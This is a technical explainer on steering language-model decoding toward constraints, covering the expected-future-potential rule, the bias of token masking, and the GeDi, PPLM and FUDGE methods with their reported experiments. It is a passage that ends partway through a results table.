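# Steering language model decoding toward a constraint: learned guides (GeDi, FUDGE) and sampling-based estimates (rollouts, sequential Monte Carlo)

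## The task: sampling text that will satisfy a constraint once it is finished

Constrained text generation means getting a language model to write text that meets a stated requirement, such as a database query that parses or a line of exactly twelve syllables. A language model writes from left to right, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text generated so far (the prefix), and runs the model again on the longer prefix. The probability p(x) of a complete text x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prefix before it.

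The obvious ways to impose a requirement are to ask for it in the prompt or to fine-tune the model on texts that meet it. Both help, but neither guarantees that the output will meet the requirement. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) point out in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* that fine-tuning never reduces a token's probability to exactly zero, so every text that was possible before remains possible. Pachet and Roy (2026) describe typical near misses in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, such as a line one syllable too long or a rhyme that almost works. People who need more than this intervene in decoding, the step at which the program picks tokens, and leave the weights of the model (the base model) unchanged. This is difficult because the requirement applies to the finished text, and the program has to pick tokens before that text exists.

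### The target distribution

A potential is a function Φ that gives each text a non-negative score. For a yes/no constraint, the score is 1 if the text satisfies it and 0 if not. For a graded constraint, the score can be any non-negative number, such as a classifier's probability that a review is positive. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, use potentials to represent very different signals in the same form, including a type checker, a test run of the code, a simulation and another language model's critique. Multiplying potentials combines several requirements, so a zero from any of them rules the text out.

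A high score alone is too weak a goal. A program that printed the same valid query every time would satisfy its constraint perfectly and be useless. What one usually wants is the base model's own range of texts, with the bad ones removed or played down. That is the target distribution:

g(x) = p(x) Φ(x) / Z, where Z = Σ p(y) Φ(y), summed over all complete texts y.

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. For a yes/no constraint, Z is also the probability that a text sampled from the base model satisfies the constraint. For a graded constraint, Z is the average score of texts sampled from the base model.

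Kim and colleagues give two reasons for preferring this target in the yes/no case. First, it preserves relative probabilities among texts that satisfy the constraint. If the base model makes "Potatoes were first cultivated in South America" 100 times as probable as the same sentence about Africa, and both satisfy the constraint, the ratio is still 100 under g. Second, of all distributions that never violate the constraint, it is the closest to the base model in KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A graded potential multiplies the ratio between two texts' probabilities by the ratio of their scores, so the scale of Φ becomes a design decision. For example, squaring every score favors higher-scoring text more strongly.

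For yes/no constraints, rejection sampling is a simple and exact way to sample from g. It draws a complete text from the base model, checks it, and tries again if it fails. This can be slow, because a success takes 1/Z draws on average. Kim and colleagues measured the success rate on two tasks. In the first, Gemma-2B, a small open model, wrote 30-token texts that had to contain the string "amazing", and about one draw in 435 did. In the second, a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on short stories had to continue a gloomy opening to a strongly positive last sentence, and about one draw in 200 succeeded. If every token can break the constraint, the success rate also falls with length. When each token has an independent 1% chance of breaking it, a 500-token text succeeds only about 0.7% of the time.

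### Constraints on prefixes and constraints on whole texts

Rejection sampling wastes most of its work on texts that went wrong early, so it helps to check the text while generating it. How much can be checked depends on the constraint. In *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025) separate syntactic constraints from semantic ones. Grammars and limits on word length are syntactic, because a parser or a letter counter can determine from a prefix whether any valid completion is left. Tone is semantic. Their example is the remark "he's got some attitude!", which is snarky even though no particular token is. Detecting such a property typically takes a neural classifier that reads the whole text, and there is no efficient way to list the texts it would accept or to update its result one token at a time.

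Some constraints can be partly checked before the text is finished. For example, Loula and colleagues test an unfinished Python program by cutting it back to its last complete statement and running it. Later code can't undo a runtime error at that point, but the absence of an error is only weak evidence about the rest of the program.

A check on the prefix determines only whether success is still possible, but the target distribution depends on how probable success is. A constraint can therefore be easy to state and check but hard to sample under. Pachet and Roy distinguish easy constraints from hard ones on grounds other than syntax versus semantics. If the text must begin with certain words, sampling is easy because the model can continue from those words. If it must have exactly twelve syllables, the result is easy to check, but sampling is hard because every token affects the probability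 of reaching exactly twelve.

### The exact rule for the next token

Drawing from g one token at a time requires the expected future potential of a prefix s, written Φ\*(s). This is the average of Φ over the complete texts that the base model would generate if it continued from s without steering. For a yes/no constraint, Φ\*(s) is the probability that the finished text satisfies the constraint.

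Now add up g(x) over all complete texts that begin with s. Each of them has probability p(s) times the probability of its remaining tokens, so p(s) comes out of the sum as a common factor, and what is left is the average that defines Φ\*. The target distribution therefore gives prefix s the total probability p(s) Φ\*(s) / Z. The same holds for the longer prefix sv, which is s followed by the token v. Dividing the second total by the first gives the probability of v after s:

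g(v | s) = p(v | s) · Φ\*(sv) / Φ\*(s).

Each candidate token's new probability is its base-model probability multiplied by the expected future potential after that token, then renormalized. The denominator, Φ\*(s), is the sum of the numerators over all candidates, so it needs no separate computation. For the empty prefix, Φ\* equals Z. This adjustment requires one factor per candidate token and leaves the model itself unchanged.

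The factor has several names. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls it expected future grammaticality, and *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) calls it future validity. Papers on sequential Monte Carlo call it the optimal twist function.

Computing the exact probability that a prefix will lead to text satisfying the constraint means summing over every possible completion. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, note that current vocabularies often exceed 100,000 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and 20 tokens still to write, there are 10^100 completions for each candidate next token. Dynamic programming can shorten the calculation for simpler models, such as an n-gram model, which looks only at the last few tokens. An n-gram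 model has a limited number of states, so all prefixes that end in the same state can share the work. A modern language model's next-token probabilities depend on the entire prefix, so in general prefixes can't share work this way.

Pachet and Roy prove that exactly computing the probability that a text will satisfy a constraint is #P-hard in general, even when the constraint only fixes the text's length. #P-hard problems are at least as hard as counting the solutions of any logical formula. Their proof constructs a model whose first m tokens are random bits, which stand for the true/false values of a formula's m variables. If the values satisfy the formula, the model ends the text at once; if not, it writes one more token first. The probability of the shorter length is then the number of solutions divided by 2^m, so computing it exactly would give the number of solutions. Nie and colleagues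 prove the same hardness for the kind of grammar used to describe programming languages, even when the base model ignores its prefix. Kim and colleagues show that, if P ≠ NP, training cannot always avoid the difficulty either, because there are a base model and a constraint, both quick to evaluate, whose target distribution no quick left-to-right model can reproduce.

These results describe worst cases, and the models in the proofs exist only to encode logic puzzles. A good approximation may still exist for a particular tone or query language. But the results imply that a practical system must estimate Φ\*, and its quality depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

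### A two-token example

Suppose every text has two tokens. The first is A with probability 0.8 or B with probability 0.2. The second token determines whether the text satisfies a yes/no constraint. The text satisfies it with probability 0.1 if the first token is A and 0.9 if it is B, so the expected future potentials are Φ\*(A) = 0.1 and Φ\*(B) = 0.9.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Base probability of the first token | 0.80 | 0.20 |
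| Expected future potential | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Target distribution (product divided by 0.26) | 31% | 69% |
| Masking only the violating second tokens | 80% | 20% |

The two products add up to Z = 0.26. Rejection sampling needs an average of 1/0.26, or about 3.8, tries per success, and A comes first in 31% of the successes. Sampling with the two expected future potentials would succeed on every try, with A still first 31% of the time.

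The last row of the table shows the result of locally constrained decoding. At each step, this method removes ("masks") the tokens that would violate the constraint and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. At the first step it removes nothing, because both A and B can still lead to a valid text, so A keeps its 80%. At the second step, after A, the tokens that satisfy the constraint hold only 10% of the probability, and the method scales them up to 100%. It doesn't lower the probability of A to account for this tenfold increase. As a result, every text satisfies the constraint, but four in five begin with A when fewer than one in three should.

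Masking replaces Φ\* in the exact rule with 1 for every token that is still allowed. Nie and colleagues show that a masked step is exact if and only if the expected future potential is the same for all allowed tokens. A low success rate therefore causes no error if all allowed tokens share it. If the constraint had a probability of 0.1 after B as well, rejection sampling would need ten tries per success on average, but masking would be exact.

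### The same failure in real text

Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, give an example that others in the field still cite. The prompt is "The Fed says", and no word may have more than five letters. With masking, one continuation breaks off after "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg". Others fail at "infl" and "meet".

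The token "mortg" has five letters, so the mask allows it. It is also very probable after "30-yr fixed", because it begins the word "mortgage". The mask then forbids the rest of the word, leaving only continuations that are extremely improbable under the base model. "Mortg" is therefore an example of token A, with a high base probability and an expected future potential close to zero. The problem starts earlier, since a sentence about the cost of a fixed-rate loan was always likely to need the long word. Sampling aimed at the target distribution shifts probability toward openings that short words can finish. The paper's own method produced "it will buy $100B in debt per month", followed by two questions in equally short words. These few printed samples illustrate the mechanism but don't show how often it occurs.

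Forbidding a single word has the same effect. Kim and colleagues give the example of forbidding "malaria", with the prefix "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of". The target distribution makes that prefix less probable from the start. A mask does nothing until the forbidden word would come next, and then forces a different word into a sentence that was leading up to "malaria". Requiring a word causes a different problem. If the program only prevents the text from ending until the word has appeared, nothing encourages the word to appear early, and the texts grow too long.

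The most probable text that satisfies the constraint can be very atypical, which is a good reason to sample instead of searching for that text to avoid such dead ends. Lew and colleagues tried the search on the same prompt with beam search, which keeps a number of the most probable prefixes at each step. With a wide beam the answer was "no", making the complete sentence "The Fed says no". The base model would write that about once in 125,000 attempts, but it is still more probable than any particular long sentence, because the long ones divide their probability among an enormous number of variants.

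### How large the bias is

Most deployed systems use locally constrained decoding. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists the open-source tools Outlines and XGrammar and the OpenAI API as examples. The paper adds that masking can fail to satisfy even the constraint itself when output length is limited. A model writing JSON, a common data format, may keep opening braces, each valid at that moment, and run out of tokens before closing them.

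The bias is easy to compute for a toy grammar used in several papers, which accepts 17 strings: 00000 and the 16 five-digit binary strings that start with 1. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculate it for a base model that picks digits at random. The string 00000 should come up 1 time in 17, but under masking it comes up half the time. Park and colleagues tested the grammar on Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct with a prompt asking for a binary string that ends in 1. The model complied about 90% of the time without the grammar, but only 30% of the time with masking. The grammar allows strings that end in 1, but once the model picks 0 as the first digit, masking forces the rest to be 0.

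Nie and colleagues measured the gap between the masked and the target distribution as a total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions agree and 1 when they do not overlap. (In the A/B example it is 0.49.) With Qwen3-8B, the distance ranged from 0.17 to 0.68 on small JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid strings, and it reached 0.996 on balanced brackets of length 16. The base model's chance of writing a valid bracket string unaided was about one in ten million, so rejection sampling would have been impractical there too. All of these languages are small enough to enumerate, which makes the exact comparison possible, but they may not be representative of the grammars people use.

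The effect is smaller on realistic tasks. When Loula and colleagues corrected for the bias in text-to-SQL, the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 55.9% under plain masking to 59.7%. The same correction made no significant difference in a task of formulating goals for a planning program. They suggest that the bias may be less severe in code-like output than in ordinary prose. That seems plausible, because a competent model with a SQL prompt would write something close to valid SQL anyway, so the expected future potential varies little among sensible next tokens. Masking may be enough for someone who needs one working query, but anyone who needs the probabilities to be right, or whose constraint concerns the tone of a whole paragraph, has to estimate Φ\*.

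### Learning the missing quantity or sampling it

Ahmed and colleagues sort earlier methods into those that learn to look ahead and those that sample. The first kind trains a guide, a model that predicts a prefix's expected future potential. A guide needs training data and must be retrained for each new constraint, but it then adds little computation per token. The second kind estimates the same quantity from several rollouts, which are completions of the prefix by the base model. Rollouts need no training and work with any constraint that a program can check, but the base model has to generate new ones for every prefix.

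The two estimates also fail in different ways. Ten rollouts after token A contain no successes about 35% of the time, and a sampler that used the resulting estimate of zero would never choose A. A guide is more likely to be somewhat wrong everywhere. If it predicted 0.15 instead of 0.1 after A, and 0.85 instead of 0.9 after B, the first token would be A 41% of the time instead of 31%. Renormalizing cancels an error that multiplies all candidates' estimates by the same factor, but not errors that differ between candidates. Nie and colleagues show that if no estimate is off by more than δ, the distribution of the next token is off by at most δ/(m − δ) in total variation, where m is the average expected future potential of the allowed tokens and δ is smaller than m. With δ = 0.05 and the example's m of 0.26, that is at most 0.24. If m is one in ten million, the bound does not apply to an error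 of 0.05, so constraints that the base model rarely meets are the hardest to steer toward with either method.

Sequential Monte Carlo is a sampling-based method that extends, weights and resamples many prefixes in parallel. Among the learned guides, FUDGE trains a predictor on unfinished texts, while GeDi computes its estimate by scoring every possible next token with two class-conditional models.

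## GeDi: scoring every next token with two class-conditional models

The exact rule for the next token needs an estimate for every candidate at every step. An ordinary text classifier can supply these estimates, but slowly, because it scores one text at a time and has to be run again with each candidate appended to the prefix. GPT-2, the base model in most of the early experiments, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so choosing one token this way takes about 50,000 runs. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) showed in *GeDi* how to get all the scores from two runs of a small language model.

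An earlier method, PPLM, changes the base model's activations instead of scoring candidate tokens. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) attaches a small classifier, with as few as about 1,000 parameters, to the base model's internal activations. At each step, PPLM runs the base model and computes how small changes to the activations stored for earlier tokens would affect the classifier's output. It then shifts those activations in the direction that makes the desired attribute more probable. After 3 to 10 such shifts, it runs the model once more and draws a token. Unchecked, the shifts soon lead to unrealistic text that the classifier still scores highly, so PPLM also penalizes KL divergence from the unmodified next-token distribution and blends the modified and unmodified distributions before drawing. Most of the computation is in the repeated forward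 and backward passes through the base model.

### Two passes and Bayes' rule

A class-conditional language model is trained on texts that each start with a label, called the control code. Given the code for "positive" or "negative", it predicts the next token of a text with that label. People normally use such a model to generate text directly. GeDi (short for "generative discriminator") uses it as a classifier, while a larger base model generates the text.

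This is cheap because a single pass of a language model gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Write q₊(v | s) for the guide's probability of token v after prefix s under the desired code, and q₋(v | s) for its probability under the opposite code. Multiplying these token by token gives q₊(sv) and q₋(sv), the probabilities of the whole lengthened prefix within each class. Bayes' rule turns them into a class probability:

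F(sv) = π₊ q₊(sv) / [π₊ q₊(sv) + π₋ q₋(sv)],

where π₊ and π₋ are the prior probabilities of the two classes, usually one half each. The program already has the products for s from earlier steps. It needs only two new passes, which can run in parallel, and a little arithmetic per candidate. Krause and colleagues put the saving at roughly 10,000-fold.

Over a long text, small differences between the two codes accumulate and drive F toward 0 or 1. GeDi therefore replaces each q(sv) in the formula with q(sv)^(α/t), where t is the number of tokens in sv and α is a scale that the guide learns in training. The steered probability of v is then proportional to

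p(v | s) · F(sv)^ω.

Setting the exponent ω above 1 strengthens the control, and Krause and colleagues set it to 30. Finally, GeDi ranks the candidate tokens by F and keeps the top ones until their steered probabilities add up to at least 0.2. It also keeps every token whose F exceeds 0.8, on the grounds that such a token is already safe enough. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero.

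Krause and colleagues made their guides by fine-tuning the 345-million-parameter GPT-2 Medium. Ordinary language-model training minimizes a generative loss L_g, the average negative log-probability of each token given the control code and the preceding tokens. On large datasets, classifiers built from generative models tend to be less accurate than models trained to classify directly. GeDi therefore adds a discriminative loss L_d, the negative log of the probability that the length-normalized formula assigns to the correct class for a complete training text. The total loss is λL_g + (1 − λ)L_d. On three datasets, guides trained with λ below 1 classified text more accurately than guides trained on L_g alone, but were worse language models.

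### One token by hand

Suppose the prefix is "The meal was", the desired class is "positive", and there are only three candidates for the next token. The prefix is equally probable under both codes, the priors are equal, and α is 1. The probabilities are invented.

| | "served" | "cold" | "lovely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Guide, positive code | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
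| Guide, negative code | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| F by Bayes' rule | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Base model times F, renormalized | 68% | 14% | 18% |
| F with length normalization | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Base model times F³⁰, renormalized | 5% | 0.01% | 95% |
| After the filter | 0% | 0% | 100% |

"Lovely" is four times as probable under the positive code as under the negative one. Length normalization takes the fourth root of that ratio, about 1.41, which lowers F from 0.80 to 1.41/2.41, or 0.59. The exponent more than offsets this reduction. The ratio of its F to the 0.50 of "served", raised to the 30th power, is about 116, so "lovely" goes from one sixth as probable as "served" to 19 times as probable. It now holds more than 0.2 of the probability by itself, and neither of the other tokens has an F above 0.8, so the filter removes both.

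### Departures from exact conditioning

Without the length normalization, the exponent and the filter, GeDi would follow the exact rule with F in place of Φ\*. In the example, that would give "lovely" 18%.

The exponent ω is the largest departure. If the label is yes or no, the target distribution does not depend on ω, because 0 and 1 stay the same when raised to any positive power, so the correct exponent is 1. In the earlier two-token example, squaring the expected future potentials would cut the share of texts that begin with A from 31% to 5%, and an exponent of 30 would practically eliminate them.

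If the potential Φ is graded, Φ^ω is also a legitimate target. The exact rule then uses the average of Φ^ω over the completions, but GeDi raises an average to the power ω. Suppose that after some token half the completions score 1 and the other half 0. The average of Φ³⁰ is still 0.5, but 0.5³⁰ is about one in a billion. A large exponent therefore steers GeDi away from tokens that could lead to either score whenever another token is more certain to score well.

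This seems to be why texts generated under Krause and colleagues' toxicity guide sometimes broke off mid-sentence. They suspected that the guide could not confidently classify a text as non-toxic until it had ended, which favored ending early. If F is 0.95 for continuing and 1 for stopping, the exact rule multiplies the odds of stopping by about 1.05, but an exponent of 30 multiplies them by 4.7. To counter the early endings, they manually biased the guide toward the non-toxic class, which is equivalent to a prior of about 88% if the other class has no bias. The bias raised F for every token, so they also had to raise the filter's threshold from 0.8 to 0.97.

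Length normalization weakens the effect of the exponent ω, increasingly so as the text grows. If "lovely" were the hundredth token instead of the fourth and nothing else changed, its advantage over "served" would shrink from a factor of 116 to a factor of 1.23. The learned α can rescale this effect but cannot remove the dependence on position. The same ω can therefore steer the text very strongly early on and only mildly later.

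In the original experiments, Krause and colleagues always took the most probable token after steering instead of sampling. They penalized words that had already occurred and varied the output only by changing the prompt. Their results therefore show how well GeDi steers, but not how closely it approximates the target distribution.

### What the class probability forecasts

F can be read as a forecast of the finished text's label as well as a judgment on the prefix. Suppose the guide reproduces its labelled data perfectly. Then q₊(s) is the total probability of all complete positive texts that begin with s. Multiplying this by π₊ gives the share of all labelled texts that are positive and begin with s. The denominator of Bayes' rule is the share that begin with s, whatever their label, so F(s) is the fraction of labelled texts beginning with s that are positive. This fraction is an expected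 future potential, and the guide gets it without any special training on unfinished texts.

However, F averages over how texts in the labelled data continue, while Φ\* depends on what the base model would write next. Suppose 70% of the labelled film reviews that open with "It starts slowly" are positive, but the base model is writing a novel and only 40% of its continuations from there would be positive. Even a guide that labels every finished text correctly would forecast 0.7 instead of 0.4. Words can also change meaning between domains. For example, "unpredictable" is praise for a plot but a complaint about a car's steering.

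GeDi's discriminative loss and length normalization weaken the connection further. The loss is computed only on complete texts, so it does not force the class probability of a prefix to equal the average over its continuations. Length normalization breaks that equality even for a perfect guide.

Comparing the two codes removes one kind of mismatch. A guide trained on film reviews gives "cinematic" a high probability whatever the prefix, but it does so under both codes, so the ratio is close to 1 and the word gets almost no boost. Only differences between the classes influence the base model, including accidental ones, such as a dialect that is more common among the texts labelled toxic.

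### The original experiments

Krause and colleagues used their 345-million-parameter guides to steer GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. For texts of 256 tokens, the base model alone took 0.060 seconds per token, GeDi took 0.095, and PPLM, with ten updates per step, took 3.116. GeDi therefore took about 1.6 times as long as the base model, and PPLM about 52 times as long.

The GeDi paper tested whether sentiment carries over between domains by training guides on film reviews and having GPT2-XL continue the openings of 50 book chapters. Crowdworkers rated how positive and how book-like each text was on scales from 1 to 5. Unsteered text averaged 3.18 for positivity. GeDi with λ = 0.6 raised this to 3.65 when steering toward positive sentiment and lowered it to 1.98 when steering toward negative, compared with 3.53 and 2.62 for PPLM. When the class-conditional models wrote the text themselves,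 raters thought 55% to 65% of it resembled film reviews. When the same models only guided GPT2-XL, raters thought this of 2% of the positive text, compared with 3% of the unsteered text.

Negative text still showed some of the review style. With λ = 0.6 the figure was 7%, and with purely generative training (λ = 1) it was 16%, while the book-likeness score fell from the base model's 4.18 to 3.62. One continuation of an office scene turned into a rant about food and ended as an online review with a rating of 0. Each model received only about 100 ratings, so the gap between 3% and 7% is only a few ratings, but 16% is harder to attribute to chance.

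For detoxification, the guide was trained on online comments labeled for toxicity. The prompts were openings of toxic comments for which a separate classifier's prediction was uncertain. Over 100 samples per model, the average human toxicity rating fell from 1.45 to 1.17 on a scale from 1 (non-toxic) to 3 (toxic), while linguistic quality rose from 3.23 to 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 4. It is safer to read this as no visible loss of quality than as an improvement, because there is no obvious reason why steering should improve the prose, and a guide with λ = 1 reached a toxicity of 1.13 with a quality of only 3.25.

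Topic control needed an extra device, because running one pass per topic becomes expensive when there are many topics. The guide instead received a topic name together with the code "true" or "false", and learned whether the name matched the text. Two passes are then enough for any number of topics. The discriminative loss mattered more here. By an automatic classifier's count, 74% of the texts matched the requested topic with λ = 0.8, against 61% with λ = 1. Human raters scored 100 texts per topic from each model, with relevance on a scale from 1 to 5:

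| Topic | Relevance, GPT2-XL | Relevance, GeDi | Quality, GPT2-XL | Quality, GeDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1.95 | 4.41 | 3.44 | 3.21 |
| Science/Tech | 1.97 | 3.45 | 3.63 | 3.58 |
| Sports | 1.31 | 3.81 | 3.49 | 3.44 |
| World | 2.75 | 3.99 | 3.44 | 3.39 |

Quality fell slightly for every topic, and most for business, which had the highest final relevance. The guide also worked with some topic names it wasn't trained on, such as "space" and "climate", though less well with long prompts.

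### Later tests

Other groups found a larger loss of fluency. In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) tested the released toxicity guide on 10,000 non-toxic prompts, sampling 25 continuations for each. The chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic fell from 52% to 22%, but perplexity rose from 25 to 60. Sampling may explain part of the contrast with the original human ratings, since always taking the top token tends to keep perplexity low.

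Liu and colleagues' own method, DExperts, is closely related to GeDi. It fine-tunes two separate models, an expert and an anti-expert, and multiplies the base probability by [q₊(v | s)/q₋(v | s)] raised to a fixed power. The ratio covers only the new token, so the steering does not weaken as the text grows. DExperts reduced the toxicity figure to 13% at a perplexity of 32. In a sentiment test, Liu and colleagues also found that GeDi made 86% of continuations positive after neutral prompts, but only 27% after prompts that led GPT-2 to write negative text every time.

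*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) showed that GeDi can penalize a dialect when its two classes differ in dialect as well as toxicity. Toxicity datasets label African-American English as toxic disproportionately often, partly because annotators misjudge it. GeDi's contrast between the classes cannot cancel this difference, and the exponent ω amplifies it. Xu and colleagues measured perplexity on non-toxic tweets in African-American English and on equivalent tweets in White-aligned English. Perplexity was about three times as high on the African-American English tweets for the unsteered model, and the ratio climbed to almost 400 as they raised ω. At the default ω of 30, perplexity on ordinary tweets was nearly infinite, so they used 0.3 for their other perplexity measurements. In a human comparison, more than 80% of annotators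 found GeDi's continuations less on topic than those of plain GPT-2.

GeDi still does well on control in a recent comparison of 12 systems. Lorandi and Belz (2026) ran every system on the same four prompt sets and averaged the results of three classifiers in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*. GeDi, on GPT2-XL, produced the requested sentiment 91.2% of the time and the requested topic 84.0% of the time. LLaMa2 70B, a 2023 chat model, reached 90.7% and 55.6% with a simple prompt. GeDi's fluency was among the lowest in the sentiment test, with a perplexity of about 99 compared with 30 for PPLM. GeDi was faster, taking 2.84 seconds per text while PPLM took 37.42, even though PPLM was steering the much smaller GPT-2 Medium.

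These figures should be treated with some caution. Lorandi and Belz ran each system's published code as a black box, and DExperts scored 50% on sentiment, no better than chance, whereas its original paper reported 95%. The low score is more likely due to a faulty set-up than to a method that never worked.

The same caution applies to the poor results for GeDi on Llama 3.1 8B in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026). When asked to rewrite articles at one of three reading levels, the steered model hit the right level 39% of the time, barely above chance. On three levels of politeness, it scored 22%, below chance, with a perplexity of 52. The guide and base model must share a tokenizer, so GPT-2 guides do not work with Llama. An and colleagues do not describe how they trained their guides.

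Their own method nonetheless competes with learned guides without using a guide model. It builds a table of how much more often each token occurs in texts of the desired class than in texts of the other classes. At each step, it takes the base model's 100 most probable tokens and boosts the half that scores highest in the table. It reached 85% on reading level and 77% on politeness. For attributes that show mainly in word choice, such a table is worth trying before training a guide.

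The GeDi and GPT-2 rows of a detoxification table in *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) probably come from different measurements, so they don't show how much GeDi reduces toxicity. The table gives GeDi the same toxicity and perplexity that Liu and colleagues measured in 2021, but it gives unsteered GPT-2 a toxicity probability of 25%, where Liu and colleagues reported 52%. As a result, GeDi's 22% looks like almost no improvement.

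Newer guides for aligning models with human preferences also score every next token at once, but they don't contrast two classes. *GenARM* (2024) trains a single language model and uses its log-probability for each token as that token's reward, so one pass scores the entire vocabulary. The token rewards add up to the reward of the whole text, and the guide learns them from preference data instead of class labels. *PARM* (2025) and *UniARM* (2026) extend this design to several preferences at once, and the user can change how much each preference counts while the base model stays frozen.

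## FUDGE and later guides: training a predictor on unfinished texts

GeDi forecasts how an unfinished text will turn out using two models trained to generate labelled text. A more direct method is to train a classifier on unfinished texts, each labelled with how it turned out. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021), short for "future discriminators for generation", did this with small classifiers that steered GPT-2 and a translation model.

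### Training and decoding step by step

The training data are complete texts, each labeled 1 if it satisfies the constraint and 0 if not. Every prefix of a text, from the first token alone to the full text, gets that text's label, so a text of 30 tokens becomes 30 training examples. A classifier B learns to predict the label from the prefix.

Many of these labels conflict, because the same prefix can lead to either outcome. Suppose 1,000 training texts begin with the same prefix and 100 of them satisfy the constraint. The prediction with the lowest average loss for that prefix is 0.1, under both the usual cross-entropy loss and squared error. Long prefixes rarely occur twice, so the classifier has to generalize from similar ones, but it still approximates the fraction of training texts with a given prefix that satisfy the constraint.

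During generation, the base model first computes its logits (unnormalized log-probabilities) for the next token. FUDGE takes the 200 most probable candidates, appends each to the prefix, and runs the classifier on the 200 lengthened prefixes. It adds the logarithm of each prediction to the candidate's logit and renormalizes. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying, so the steered probability of token v after prefix s is proportional to

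p(v | s) · B(sv).

This is the exact rule with B in place of Φ\*, apart from the shortlist. GeDi scores the whole vocabulary in two passes, while FUDGE has to evaluate each candidate separately. Yang and Klein limited the computation by using LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, that were far smaller than the base model.

The shortlist rules out every other token, even one that would almost guarantee success. In a test on topic control, cutting the list from 200 candidates to 100 lowered the success score from 0.59 to 0.54, and doubling it to 400 raised the score to 0.61. A shorter list would probably lower the score more for a constraint that calls for rare words.

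One published output shows how the classifier looks ahead. The line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. After the first seven syllables, "for this shall be the end. That's", the word "clear" would have put the rhyme on the eighth. The steered model wrote "pretty" first, which moved "clear" to the tenth.

### Whose continuations the classifier learns from

As with GeDi, the fraction the classifier learns equals the expected future potential only if the training texts continue each prefix as the base model would. The simplest way to ensure this is to train on the base model's own output. For their experiments with couplets and topics, Yang and Klein sampled 10 million texts from their base model, GPT2-Medium. They needed no human labels, because a program can check a text for meter, rhyme or a particular word.

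No program can check formality, so for the formality experiment Yang and Klein used GYAFC, a human-written corpus of formal and informal sentences. The base model was a Spanish-to-English translator. Its continuations may not resemble the corpus, and they depend on a Spanish sentence that the classifier isn't given. Yang and Klein therefore had to assume that, given the English prefix, formality is independent of the Spanish source.

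To use human judgments without this mismatch, one can train a classifier on complete human-written texts, use it to label complete texts from the base model, and train the guide on prefixes of those labeled texts. The labels can still be wrong, but the continuations come from the base model.

### Several requirements at once

For the couplet task, Yang and Klein trained separate predictors for iambic meter, rhyme, and ending a sentence. The rhyme and sentence-ending predictors also received the number of syllables left, and the rhyme predictor received the required sound. At each step, FUDGE added the logarithms of all three predictions to the logits. Using separate predictors made learning feasible because the 10 million training texts contained practically no correct couplets, so a single classifier for all three requirements would have had almost no positive examples.

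The sum of the logarithms is correct only if the requirements are conditionally independent given the prefix. Suppose that after token X, half of the completions are both short and polite, and the rest are neither. After token Y, half are short and the other half are polite. The chance of satisfying both requirements is 0.5 after X and 0 after Y, but the product of the separate predictions is 0.25 in both cases, so the guide scores the two tokens equally. Dependence between the requirements does no harm if the true joint probability differs from the product by the same factor for every candidate token.

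For topics, the guide predicted whether a given word would occur later in the text. Each topic was a list of N words, and adding the logarithms of all N probabilities would have required every word on the list to appear. Yang and Klein multiplied the sum by λ/N, with λ set to 4, which on average amounts to requiring λ words chosen at random from the list. Doubling λ raised the topic score from 0.59 to 0.76 but also raised perplexity from 41 to 57. The sum treats the words as independent, which they are not, since a text that mentions an orbit is more likely to mention the Earth. Yang and Klein acknowledge that this assumption may be imperfect.

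Spangher, Hua and colleagues (2023), in *Sequentially Controlled Text Generation*, tested the effect of dropping an independence assumption from a guide. The task was to write news articles in which each sentence had a prescribed role, such as "main event" or "evaluation". One guide considered only the current sentence's role, another also considered the earlier roles, and a third used the roles of the entire article. With FUDGE's decoding rule, annotators found the right role in 44%, 64% and 67% of sentences respectively, compared with 20% for unsteered GPT-2. All the published percentages are multiples of 1/45, which suggests that each system was judged on 45 sentences. If so, the second guide would have got nine more sentences right than the first, and the third only one more than the second. The classifier was fairly weak, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, at most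 1) of 0.61. Spangher and colleagues suggest that a weak classifier can still steer if it gets the relative differences between candidates right.

Each additional guide also has to run at every step. *Merge and Guide* (2025) avoids this by merging the guides' parameters into one model before decoding, for example by interpolation, so each step needs only one guide pass.

### The 2021 experiments

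In the couplet experiment, GPT2-Medium wrote a second line for the closing couplet of each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets, given the first, and a rule-based program checked the result. In the topic experiment, the same model continued each of 20 neutral openings three times for each of seven topics, producing 420 texts of 80 tokens. The topic score is the average number of different topic words in a text, excluding words on the list given to the guide.

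| Method | Couplets: success rate | Couplets: perplexity | Topics: score | Topics: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Medium, unsteered | 0 | 44 | 0.22 | 37 |
| Fine-tuned GPT2-Medium | 0.21 | 56 | 0.28 | 25 |
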